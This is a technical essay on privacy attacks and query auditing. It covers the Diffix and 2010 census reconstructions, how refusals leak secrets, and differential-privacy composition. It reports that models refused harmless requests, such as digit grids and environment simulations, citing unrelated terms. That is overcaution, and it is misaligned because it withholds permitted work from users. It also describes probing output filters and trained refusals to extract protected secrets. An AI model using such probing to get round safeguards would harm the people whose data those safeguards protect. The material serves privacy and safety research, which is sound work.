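In practice, a questioner has to describe each random group in whatever language the system accepts. Diffix, a product from the startup Aircloak, made that difficult. It sat between an analyst and a database and answered an unlimited number of counting questions, with noise added. Repeating a question produced the same noise, so the analyst couldn't average it away. Diffix also suppressed very small counts and rejected many kinds of question. Most importantly, it added more noise for each condition in a question. Listing a random group's members took many conditions,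 which raised the noise in the answer to around √*n*.

From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could defeat its system. Cohen and Nissim (2019) describe how they defeated it in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*. They found short descriptions that picked out groups random enough for the attack. Knowing the customers' identification numbers, they tried to learn which loans in a table of real loans from a Czech bank had a certain status. They worked on four sets of between 73 and 142 loans and asked 3,500 questions about each set. The linear program correctly classified all 455 loans.

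The noise in these answers had a standard deviation of 4, while √*n* for the four sets ranged from about 8.5 to 12. The result is therefore roughly what the second theorem would predict, although its bounds are too loose to guarantee anything for databases this small.

Cohen and Nissim also ran simulations to see how much noise the attack could tolerate. With 100 records and 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99% when the noise's standard deviation reached 5, and below 95% when it reached 7. At a standard deviation of 4, about 1,150 questions were enough for 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell gradually as the noise increased, with no sharp point at which the records became safe. Solving each linear program took less than four seconds on a laptop.

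Aircloak confirmed the attack and said it had fixed the weakness and another that a second team had found. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes what followed. The company barred mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. In a second bounty programme in 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got round the new rule and recovered secret bits with more than 95% accuracy. Aircloak then restricted the permitted questions again. Separately, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, found that Diffix's noise could reveal private attributes because it depended on the data.

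Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues praise Aircloak's openness but think this sort of arms race may never end. Each repair blocks a known way of describing random groups, and the theorem still applies to any that remain.

The repairs also made the product less useful. In *Diffix Elm*, Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2022) present a later version that allows only the most essential kinds of question. They write that earlier versions were never widely used, partly because the restrictions made them hard to work with. Diffix Elm still sets no limit on the number of questions. Its designers consider it weaker than differential privacy with strict settings, but much easier to use. They tested it against every attack they knew of, which provides good evidence about those attacks but little about attacks not yet invented. In the system's favour, Francis and colleagues note that reports of malicious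 re-identification are rare, even though many organisations release data with no mathematical guarantee.

### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau ran a far larger test on its own publications. After the 2010 census, it had published billions of statistics, many of them about single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. It had swapped some households between locations to protect people's answers, but otherwise it relied mainly on publishing only totals.

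The Bureau's researchers took 6.2 billion statistics from nine tables and used linear programming to infer the block, age, sex, race and ethnicity of every person in the country. Of the records they produced, 46.48% exactly matched at least one real person on the same block. They then compared the records with commercial data that included names and, by their count, correctly identified 16.85% of the population.

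An intruder with better outside information would have identified more people. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (Hullman, 2021) reports that in the Bureau's worst case, where the intruder already has everyone's correct name and address, the share correctly identified rises to 58%, or about 180 million people. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". The Bureau gave them as its main reason for using differential privacy in the 2020 census.

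Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never checked how many matches guessing would produce. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed national patterns, then generated more people at random and looked for them on those blocks. In 52.6% of cases, the block contained someone of the same age and sex. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be correct 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's match rate of 46.48%.

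Other findings also suggested that matches were occurring by chance. The Bureau's match rate was three times as high on large blocks as on small ones, although reconstruction should be easiest on blocks with few people. When the Bureau repeated the experiment after swapping half of all households into different blocks, the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%.

Small blocks fit this account less well. On blocks with fewer than ten people, the reconstruction matched a little over 20% of records on all four characteristics, while random guesses matched on age and sex alone only 2.6% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper explain that the key table gives ages in five-year groups, so a guess at the exact year would be right about a fifth of the time. They add that anyone can rearrange this table into individual records with near-perfect accuracy. They thereby concede a good deal, since this means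 the reconstruction was probably getting nearly everything right on small blocks except the exact age.

They also argued that an intruder couldn't tell which of the reconstructed records were correct, and that the census asks only for basic facts that are often available elsewhere. In a reply to Hullman, Ruggles wrote that a private investigator would give up after finding that most of the records were wrong.

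The Bureau's researchers and their collaborators answered in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), published in a journal as *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2025). They used 34 tables, grouped ages into the 38 bands used in the block-level tables, and proved that at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ in any respect from the confidential ones.

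They also showed that an intruder can identify many of the correct records without seeing any confidential data. If only one set of records fits a block's published tables, that set must be right. An intruder can use this test to verify that the reconstruction is perfect for 70% of blocks. These blocks tend to be smaller, and they contain 97 million people, a little under a third of the population.

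Abowd and colleagues proposed a different baseline for chance, which is how well someone could guess a person's answer if that person's own record had been left out of the census. In a block of 20 people, suppose 12 are non-Hispanic White and exactly one is Hispanic White. Guessing "non-Hispanic White" for everyone is right 12 times, and it works just as well for any one of the 12 if that person's record is missing. These correct guesses reveal a fact about the neighbourhood. But without the Hispanic White resident's record, the block's figures would show no Hispanic White residents. If an intruder who knows everyone's age and sex can use the tables to pick that person out, the disclosure must come from the person's own census form.

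This baseline also addresses an objection in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, which showed how much one can infer by assuming that everyone belongs to the majority group on their block. The Bureau's researchers agree that such inferences are legitimate, so they focused on people who differ from the majority. The perfectly reconstructed blocks contained 3.4 million such people whose age and sex made them unique. An intruder could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, the same as with the confidential records.

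Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the original match rates proved little without a comparison. The later study supplied one, but it doesn't settle how much harm would follow. Abowd and colleagues reply that US law forbids using census data to learn a named person's answers, whether or not the answers are sensitive. They add that redistricting consultants and local demographers already keep lists of names and addresses and would like to improve them. They found that the differential privacy used in 2020 blocked their attack and that more household swapping would not have, but they acknowledge that undiscovered attacks might still work.

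The Bureau may no longer be able to use that defence. Wang reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (June 2026) that a new order bans it from adding noise to its statistics to protect privacy. If its answers have to be exact, the Bureau can protect people only by giving fewer answers. In August, the Georgetown Center for Children and Families warned in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that the public could lose detailed figures on race and ethnicity. Bureau officials have conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

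## What a refusal reveals

A system that has to give exact answers can still protect people by refusing some questions. Query auditing means choosing which questions to refuse by checking what each new answer would reveal when combined with the earlier ones. An auditor would have refused to give the payroll colleague the second total, provided it could tell that the same person had received the first. But a questioner can also learn from a refusal.

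### Checking afterwards and deciding in advance

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, describes two kinds of auditor. An offline auditor checks whether a list of past questions and answers has already revealed something forbidden. An online auditor receives questions one at a time and must decide whether to answer each one.

Some offline tests are simple. Suppose a payroll system reports the highest salary in any group. It reports 90,000 for Ana and Ben, and 40,000 for Ana and Cara. Ana therefore earns at most 40,000, so Ben must earn 90,000.

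In the general test, each person's ceiling is the lowest maximum reported for any group they belong to. Ana and Cara have a ceiling of 40,000, and Ben has one of 90,000. If a reported maximum is the ceiling of only one member of its group, that member must earn exactly that amount, so Ben earns 90,000. The 40,000 maximum doesn't reveal anyone's salary, because either Ana or Cara could be earning it.

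Although this test is correct, an online auditor can't safely use it by working out the true answer to the new question, adding it to the list, and refusing if the test finds a disclosure.

### Fifteen, and then a refusal

The standard example, which Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, uses a database of three real numbers. A questioner asks for their sum and gets 15, which doesn't reveal any of them. The questioner then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses.

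The largest number can't be below 5, because the sum would then be less than 15. If it is above 5, the answer is safe to give. If it is 7, for instance, any of the three could be the 7, and the other two could be any numbers up to 7 that add up to 8. If the largest number is 5, all three numbers must be 5. The auditor refuses only in this case, so a refusal reveals the whole database, just as the answer "5" would have.

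The offline test assumes that the questioner learns only from answers. When a program uses the test to decide whether to answer, its refusals depend on the hidden numbers, so anyone who knows the rule can infer something about those numbers from a refusal.

An auditor that doesn't keep track of its own refusals can reveal even more. In another of Shmatikov's examples, every number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent anyone from narrowing a number down to a range one unit wide. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, which implies that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then reports that the second and third numbers add up to 50, which looks safe by itself. But that sum rules out a second number of 99 or more, so the first two numbers are both between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

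*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) proposed working out everything that each refusal reveals and using it to audit later questions. The method handles a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics. It would address the example with the ranges, where the harm came from a later answer. But in the example with the sum of 15, the refusal itself causes the harm, so an auditor has to consider what a refusal would reveal before making one.

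### Refusals that the questioner could have predicted

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a stricter solution, later published in a journal version titled *Denials leak information* (2013). An auditor is simulatable if a second program, the simulator, can reproduce all its decisions without access to the data, using only the earlier questions, the answers already given and the new question. The questioner has all this information too, so a refusal adds nothing to what the questioner could have worked out alone.

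A designer can build such an auditor by having it ignore the true answer and check every answer that is still possible. The auditor refuses if any of them would reveal a forbidden value. After disclosing that three numbers add up to 15, it always refuses to state the maximum, because a maximum of 5 is possible and would reveal that all three numbers are 5. The refusal no longer reveals that the numbers are equal, but the auditor also withholds harmless answers, such as the maximum of 3, 5 and 7.

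Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that a program can audit questions that ask for a maximum in this way. It only has to try finitely many possible answers, because all values between two neighbouring earlier answers have the same effect.

A simulatable auditor may have to refuse many questions whose answers would be harmless. Suppose the payroll system has reported that the highest salary among four employees is 90,000, and someone asks for the highest among the first three. If the fourth employee is the top earner, the new answer will be lower and will expose that employee's salary, so the auditor must always refuse. If no two salaries are equal and each employee is equally likely to earn the most, the answer would have been harmless three times out of four.

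Totals don't have this drawback when salaries can be any real number, because whether a set of totals reveals one person's salary depends only on which groups the questions covered. An auditor would refuse the payroll colleague's second question whatever the salaries were, so the refusal would reveal nothing about them.

The strict rule, however, makes a system useless for yes-or-no secrets, because an auditor that guards against every possible answer must refuse the first question. If a company counts how many members of a group received a bonus, the answer might be "all" or "none", and either would reveal whether each member received one. Shmatikov suggests that auditors of such data should consider the actual values, but then their refusals can leak information again.

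The strict rule can also be too lenient, because it counts only exact disclosure as a breach. If nobody earns more than 70,000 and two employees earn 138,000 between them, each must earn at least 68,000. Neither salary is known exactly, but most people would consider both disclosed.

Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also defined compromise in terms of probability. Divide the range of possible salaries into small intervals. For any person and any interval *I*, let *P*(*I*) be the probability, before any questions, that the person's salary lies in *I*. The answers are safe if

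1 − λ ≤ *P*(*I* | answers) / *P*(*I*) ≤ 1 / (1 − λ)

for every person and every interval, where λ sets how much change is acceptable. With λ = 0.5 and five equally likely pay bands, the questioner's confidence in any band must stay between 10% and 40%.

They showed that a simulatable auditor can apply this definition to sums. The auditor generates random databases that fit the answers given so far, calculates the new answer for each, and refuses if too many of these answers would break the limits. It never uses the real salaries to decide. It also allows a small chance of a breach, which makes it much less rigid. If each of 100 employees has an even chance of a bonus, the probability that all of them received one is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which an auditor can reasonably ignore.

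The guarantee depends on how well the auditor's starting probabilities reflect what the questioner already knows. A questioner who already knows most of the salaries in a department can learn much more from their total than the auditor's calculation allows for.

Auditing a large database may require few refusals. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) reached this conclusion in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* for sums when the aim is to prevent exact disclosure. With *n* employees, up to *n* − 1 independent totals can leave every salary undetermined, so a database of a million people can answer many questions before refusals become common. After *n* − 1 such totals, the auditor must refuse every total that the questioner can't already calculate from the earlier ones.

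This is encouraging for ordinary users who want statistics, but less reassuring about a determined questioner, who may be satisfied with a close estimate of every salary.

### Auditing yes-or-no secrets

The possible values of a secret also affect how much a set of totals reveals. Shmatikov gives this example:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1,  *y* + *z* = 1,  *x* + *z* = 1.

If the unknowns can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many solutions, such as *x* = *y* = 0.2, *w* = 0.6 and *z* = 0.8. An auditor designed for real numbers would therefore allow all three answers. But if the unknowns are bits, there is only one solution. The last two equations make *x* and *y* equal, and they can't both be 1 because the first total is 1. So both are 0, and *w* and *z* are 1.

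An auditor for bits has to take this into account, which makes even the offline test difficult. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in 2003 that deciding whether a set of counts reveals anyone's bit is coNP-complete. Jonsson and Krokhin explain and extend the result in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (2008). If nothing has leaked, there is a proof that anyone can check quickly. For each person, it gives one list of bits that fits the answers with that person's bit as 0, and another with it as 1. No known method can quickly find those lists, or establish that they don't exist, in every case, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

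Jonsson and Krokhin show that the problem is already this hard when every question covers three people and every answer is 1. They also classified every type of question about attributes with a limited number of values as either having a fast auditing method or being coNP-complete to audit. Part of the classification depended on a conjecture that Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved in 2017. Raising the standard of protection slightly can also make auditing much harder. For some types of question, a program can quickly tell whether the answers narrow a value to one possibility, but not whether they narrow it to two.

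These are worst-case results, and an auditor can take a cautious shortcut by requiring every person to have a partner with the opposite bit who appears in exactly the same questions. Swapping the partners' bits would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal either person's bit. This auditor will refuse some harmless questions. It also has to look at the real bits to find the pairs, so it isn't simulatable.

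### Filters as auditors

An output filter makes the same kind of decision as an online auditor. How much its refusals can leak depends on what it reads.

A classifier that scores only the user's question may have secret settings, but it uses text the user already has, and its decision would be the same whatever the model's answer was. A classifier that scores the draft answer uses text the user can't see, just as the unsafe auditor used the true maximum.

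Suppose a payroll assistant answers questions about a new hire, but an output filter blocks any draft that confirms a salary. A user asks whether the new hire earns 49,000, then 50,000, and the assistant says no both times. When the user asks about 51,000, the filter blocks the answer, which reveals the salary. A filter that blocked the answer to every question about the new hire's pay would have revealed nothing, but it would also have blocked answers to harmless questions, such as whether the new hire earns at least the legal minimum.

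Trained refusals are harder to classify. The model that refuses also holds the knowledge, so its decision could depend on whether a guess is correct as well as on how the user phrased it. The linear probe in Anthropic's newer system could have the same problem because it reads the model's activations. A provider could avoid this by deciding from the question alone, but would lose the added protection of an exchange classifier. A filter that uses more information may be harder to trick but may also leak more when it refuses.

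Memorisation filters stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. If such a filter works perfectly, any passage it allows can't be in the training text, and a block is evidence that the passage is there. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that these filters can disclose training text, and in a simulation they disclosed secret strings that the model had not memorised. Training the model with differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because the guarantee covers the weights but not a filter that consults the original text.

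Researchers have found that a filter that pools queries from all users can reveal whether someone else has submitted a similar query. A provider that stores past queries for monitoring may therefore create a new privacy problem for its users.

Sometimes a refusal contains the secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports on 895 adversarial trials in which a protected value was already in the text the model was processing. The model's final answer included the value in 52 trials, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted it. Three of the nine configurations never leaked, so the mistake is avoidable.

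Other information returned with a refusal can give the secret away. *TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that choose from a list of options and return a score for each one. In one invented case, a dispatcher may learn that a parcel is late but not whether the cause was a missed transfer or a sorting backlog. The researchers instructed the models to select "withhold" instead of naming the cause. One model did so in 98.96% of cases, but the cause usually had the highest score among the remaining options, so anyone who read the scores could identify it. Across the nine models, 91.88% to 99.93% of responses revealed the cause, directly or through the scores.

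Taking the causes off the list helped but did not solve the problem. Given two possible causes, a program trained on the models' full output scores picked the right one 62.85% to 75.35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the selected category, it did little better than guessing. Most chatbot users never see these scores, so the result matters mainly for services that return them to other software.

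### A restricted subject or a correct guess

The information in a refusal depends on how much more likely the system is to refuse when the questioner's guess is right. Let *p* be the questioner's initial confidence in the guess, *r*₁ the chance of a refusal if it is right and *r*₀ the chance if it is wrong. After a refusal, the questioner's confidence should be

*p′* = *p* *r*₁ / (*p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀).

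With four equally likely pay bands, *p* is 0.25. If the assistant refuses 90% of the time when the user names the right band and 10% of the time otherwise, a refusal raises the user's confidence to 0.75. If it refuses 90% of the time in both cases, a refusal shows only that the assistant tends to refuse questions about pay bands, and the user's confidence stays at 0.25.

Some refusals by current models are closer to the second case. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Fable 5.1 refused harmless requests involving grids of digits and labelled them a computer security matter. With one set of forty digits, the model refused no requests when the digits were written compactly, but it refused 44% when they were separated by spaces. The correct answers were the same in both versions, which suggests that the system was reacting to the prompt and not to the answer,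 though the paper does not call this proof.

*GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models. Some cited Anthropic's terms on reverse engineering or copying model outputs, which have nothing to do with dangerous knowledge. Only 24 refusals included part of an answer. These may be more informative because the user can read the partial answer and see where it stopped.

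A model may also refuse because it lacks the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared these refusals with safety-based ones inside open-weight models and found that the two kinds share a dominant pattern of internal activity, with further differences specific to each. A user who sees only a brief refusal may be unable to tell which kind it is, in which case it would be a mistake to treat the refusal as evidence that the model has the knowledge.

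For hazardous subjects, a single refusal therefore usually reveals little more than that the subject is restricted, which the provider may have already announced. Even if a filter's decisions depend on the draft, each decision to allow or block a complete answer conveys at most one bit. That could be enough for someone with a list of candidates to confirm a short fact, such as a name or a number. It's a very slow way to obtain long instructions, although a questioner who can compare allowed and blocked requests across many accounts would have an advantage.

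### When an audit finds no leak

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, explain why it is much harder to show that a filter is safe than to show that it leaks. Anyone can confirm a leak by running the prompt that caused it and looking at the output. To certify that there is no leak, an auditor has to rule out every prompt in a stated range, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. A provider could therefore test its filter with thousands of prompts, find no leaks and still have missed one.

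Feng and Stiller proved that this certification problem is coNP-complete for a general model that always gives the same response to the same prompt. Auditing counts of secret bits is in the same class. Under standard assumptions, the problem is harder still if the model's responses involve chance and the auditor must certify that no prompt leaks with more than a given probability. These results cover models in general and don't show that any particular commercial model is impossible to certify. Feng and Stiller also identified restricted designs for which certification is fast.

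To measure what ordinary testing misses, researchers planted invented 16-character secrets in two open-weight models and trained the models to refuse requests for them. They then tried all 4,096 prompts they could build from a fixed set of phrases. In 30 of 48 combinations of secret and model version, the model leaked the secret on at least one prompt.

An auditor who tried only 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41.06% of those 30 cases. Most of the expected misses came from 13 cases in which seven or fewer prompts produced the secret. When only one prompt produces the secret, the auditor must try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

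If 256 prompts chosen at random from the 4,096 produce no leak, as many as 46 of the 4,096 could still leak, at 95% confidence, and a questioner needs to find only one of them.

Feng and Stiller also tested a way of choosing prompts that favoured phrases which had already produced leaks. Once a secret had leaked, this method found many more prompts that leaked it. But it typically missed 43.33% of leaking cases entirely, no better than random selection, because there are no earlier leaks to guide the choice of prompts until the first one appears.

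Even a complete check applies only to the prompts and conditions tested. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in batches instead of one at a time, one more case leaked. A separate search with other prompts also recovered that case's secret, although the one-at-a-time check had found no leak in any of its 4,096 prompts.

An output filter offers a more direct guarantee. If it replaces every answer that its judge classifies as a leak with a fixed safe message, no such answer can reach the user. The guarantee depends on the judge, which may miss a secret written in an unfamiliar code. The judge also checks only the text of the answer, not what replacing it reveals. If the model rarely produces the safe message on its own, a user who sees it can infer that the filter has just blocked a leak, as in the payroll example with the guess of 51,000.

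In all these tests, each prompt was a separate conversation, and a response counted as a leak only if it contained the whole secret. If a model had given the first eight characters in one answer and the last eight in another, the audit would have recorded no leak.

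## How leakage adds up over a series of questions

An audit that checks each answer separately can miss a secret revealed half in one answer and half in another, so a provider needs a way to measure what a whole series of answers reveals. Database researchers can do this for personal records with differential privacy, which limits how much any answer can depend on one person's record. Composition theorems combine those limits into a total for the series.

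### The limit on one answer

Suppose a payroll system reports how many employees received a bonus and adds random noise to the count. Let *D* be the database and *D′* the same database with one employee's record added or removed. The system *K* provides ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*K*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) credits this definition to Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry. A smaller ε means stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, *e*^ε is about 1.105, so one employee's record can make an answer at most 10.5% more likely. Since one person changes the count by at most 1, noise with an average size of 10 is enough if it has the right distribution.

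A questioner who knows everyone's bonus except Ana's might think there is a 50% chance that she received one. A single answer can raise that to 52.5% at most. This limit holds whatever the questioner already knows, whereas the probabilistic auditor in the previous section relied on a guess about that knowledge.

Many systems use a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. Roughly, δ is the chance that the ε limit fails.

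### A hundred answers

If the system answers *k* questions and each answer satisfies the limit with the same ε, the ratios multiply, so all the answers together satisfy it with *k*ε. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) calls this the basic composition theorem. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1, the total is 10. Since *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000, the limit would allow the questioner's confidence about Ana to rise from 50% to 99.995%.

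That total assumes that every answer points towards the truth as strongly as it can. In practice some noisy answers point the wrong way and partly cancel the others. The advanced composition theorem takes account of this. In the form given by *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), it replaces *k*ε with

ε′ = √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) × ε + *k*ε(*e*^ε − 1),

where δ′ is a small extra chance of failure that the designer chooses. With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the hundred answers have a total of 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3.

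| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Basic bound | Advanced bound (δ′ = 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 |

Both bounds are valid, so a designer can use the lower one, which is the basic bound for a short series. An optimal theorem gives the exact total, according to *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023).

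A total of 6.3 would still allow the questioner to reach 99.8% confidence about Ana, but these figures are upper limits. If the questioner asks for the same bonus count 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, the evidence about Ana averages only about 0.5 on this scale, enough to raise the questioner's confidence from 50% to about 62%. The designer quotes 6.3 because the guarantee has to cover unlucky cases too.

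When ε is small, the first term of the formula dominates, and it grows with the square root of *k*. A system therefore has to double its noise to answer four times as many questions with the same total leakage. To answer about *n* questions on *n* people, it has to add noise of around √*n* to each count, which is also the level at which Dinur and Nissim's efficient reconstruction attack stops working.

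A designer can treat the total as a budget and have the system stop answering when it runs out. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that if the designer fixes the overall budget at the start, the system can choose ε for each question as it goes, and the bound on total leakage is still as tight as under advanced composition.

### Questions chosen along the way

These guarantees hold even if the questioner chooses each question based on earlier answers. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) shows that the bound is the same with or without this adaptation. Each answer satisfies its limit for every possible question, whatever the questioner has already learned, so no sequence of questions can exceed the total.

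Adaptivity can, however, reduce the number of questions that a system can answer accurately. Bun, Steinke and Ullman (2019) compared three arrangements in *Make Up Your Mind*. In the offline arrangement, the system receives all the questions at once. In the online arrangement, the questioner still fixes the questions beforehand, but the system has to answer each one before receiving the next. In the adaptive arrangement, the questioner chooses each question after reading the previous answers. The three are essentially equivalent if the system has to handle any counting question, but they proved that for some narrower families of questions, the number it can answer accurately differs exponentially between arrangements.

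Employees' bonus histories can illustrate one family of questions. Each history is a string with one digit per year, so 1010 means bonuses in the first and third years. Each question is what fraction of employees have a history that begins with any of the sequences on a given list. In an example from Bun and colleagues, the list is 0, 10, 001 and 110, and the string 1010 counts because it begins with 10.

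A system that has all the lists at the start can replace each history with the longest listed sequence it begins with. This changes none of the answers but leaves far fewer possible records, and private methods work much better when there are few possibilities. With *n* employees, the system can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with √*n*, each to within one percentage point. In the online arrangement, it can't shorten the histories this way because the later lists aren't available yet, and it can answer at most roughly *n*² questions at the same accuracy.

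The proof uses a series in which the wording of each question reveals the correct answers to all the earlier ones but not to any later one. An offline system can read nearly all the answers off the last question and needs the private data only once, while an online system has to use it for every question.

The gap between online and adaptive questioning comes from a different task. The database holds *n* secret bits, and each question asks for a list of guesses at them that is slightly better than chance but has as little as possible in common with certain other lists. The system can produce such a list by randomised response, copying each bit with a probability slightly above one half and flipping it otherwise. If the questioner fixes every question beforehand, the system can answer all of them with the same list, even if there are exponentially many.

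An adaptive questioner adds the system's earlier answers to the lists to avoid, which forces the system to make fresh guesses each time, and then takes a majority vote. If each list gets about 55% of the bits right, a vote among 101 independent lists gets about 84% right. No differentially private system can allow that accuracy, so the number of adaptive questions it can answer accurately stays below a fixed limit, however large the database is.

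Bun and colleagues call these families "somewhat contrived", and they left open whether online and adaptive questioning ever differ for counting questions. They also studied threshold questions, such as what fraction of employees earn less than 30,000. Answering these online is exponentially harder than answering them offline under the strict definition, but a system that accepts a small δ can answer exponentially many, even when they are adaptive. So adaptive questioning doesn't always sharply reduce the number of questions a system can answer. A chatbot can't use any of the offline methods, though, because its users send one message at a time and expect a reply to each.

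### Facts that belong to nobody

Composition matters when each answer draws on the private data again. A developer can instead apply differential privacy once, while training the model. The guarantee then covers the finished weights and anything a user computes from them, so even a million questions reveal no more about any one training document than ε allows. Limiting the number of answers from a model trained without differential privacy provides no comparable guarantee.

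Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, here one training document, but a provider with a hazardous fact to hide needs to protect the fact itself. If a company's secret pay scale appears in 100 training documents, removing any one of them makes little difference to what the model learns, so the model can satisfy the definition of differential privacy and still state the pay scale in full.

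For a group of *c* records, the limit weakens from *e*^ε to *e*^(*c*ε), so at ε = 0.1 a fact found in 100 documents has a limit of *e*¹⁰, the same limit as for 100 answers about one person. Dwork and Naor don't regard this as a defect, because they "specifically aim to disclose aggregate information about large groups", which is the purpose of a statistical database.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a more ambitious promise, that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved that this promise is impossible to keep. In their example, exact heights are secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone has heard that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark alone reveals little, but combined with the database it reveals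 Gross's height, even if Gross isn't in the database.

The general proof constructs a remark of this kind for any useful database. Suppose the secret is written as a string of bits, such as 101, and the database's answers can be converted into an unpredictable string, such as 011. Someone who knows both can compare them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, to get 110. On its own, 110 reveals nothing, because any secret could have produced it. Anyone who also has the database's answers can reverse the comparison and recover 101. Error-correcting codes make the method work even if the answers are noisy.

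The proof works only if people can learn something from the answers that they couldn't have guessed, and a database without such answers is useless. Dwork and Naor admit that their adversary is "arguably contrived", since somebody who knows the secret has to prepare the hint. They conclude that no guarantee that holds against every kind of outside knowledge can ensure that a fact will stay hidden. Differential privacy guarantees only that a person's own record will make little difference to the answers.

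### A leakage budget for a forbidden fact

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues tried to set a limit on leakage of the fact itself. By their measure from the first section, *p′* × log(*p′* / *p*), the leakage is 0.9 × ln(3.6), or about 1.15 nats, when the questioner's confidence rises from 0.25 to 0.9. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

A filter meets the standard for *k* questions if its expected leakage, averaged over the answers it might let through, is at most ε. This ε is an amount of information, not the ε of differential privacy. The limit has to hold for the worst set of *k* questions and for every starting belief in Φ, a collection that the provider has to specify.

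Only forbidden conclusions count as leakage here. A questioner who becomes certain of the wrong pay band has learned nothing the provider wanted to hide, though the change would count as leakage under an ordinary measure of information.

Checking every possible set of *k* questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem. If a filter keeps the expected leakage from any single question to ε, then for *k* questions

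total leakage ≤ *k*ε + *I*₂ + *I*₃ + … + *I*ₖ,

where *I*ⱼ measures how closely answer *j* is related to the earlier answers for someone who already knows the secret. These extra terms are zero if the secret determines every answer, or if the answers are unrelated to one another once the secret is known.

The colleague's two payroll totals in the first section show why the extra terms matter. Someone who already knows the new hire's salary can calculate the second total from the first, so the two answers are as closely related as possible, and *I*₂ is large. The theorem still holds, but the budget of *k*ε no longer describes the risk. Subtraction and similar methods work because the answers share something other than the secret, in this case the pay of the other seven employees. The simple budget is reliable mainly when the answers share nothing besides the secret.

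The theorem also covers only questions fixed in advance and assumes the filter can't see earlier conversations. In the paper's experiments, however, the questioner used earlier answers to write later questions.

Extending the theorem isn't straightforward. Differential privacy handles adaptive questions because its limit holds whatever the questioner knows. Here the limit holds only for beliefs in Φ, and each answer changes the questioner's beliefs. A provider could include in Φ every belief that someone might reach during the questioning. But it would then have to plan for a questioner who already has the first payroll total and needs only the second. A filter that is safe against that person has to withhold the second total almost every time.

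### Refusing at random

Glukhov and colleagues describe one filter that meets their standard. It passes on the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a fixed safe message, such as an empty reply. The probability is

*t* = ε / (the most that one answer could leak),

or 1 if that is smaller. The choice works like a weighted coin toss and doesn't depend on what the model was going to say. A refusal therefore reveals nothing, which solves the problem of the previous section.

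Dividing a leakage limit among many questions can leave the system able to answer very few of them. Suppose a provider allows a total of 0.1 nats over 50 questions, and one answer could leak as much as 0.5 nats. Each question gets 0.1 / 50 = 0.002 nats, so *t* is 0.002 / 0.5 = 0.004. The system can therefore answer 0.4% of the time if the extra terms are zero, and may have to answer less often if they aren't.

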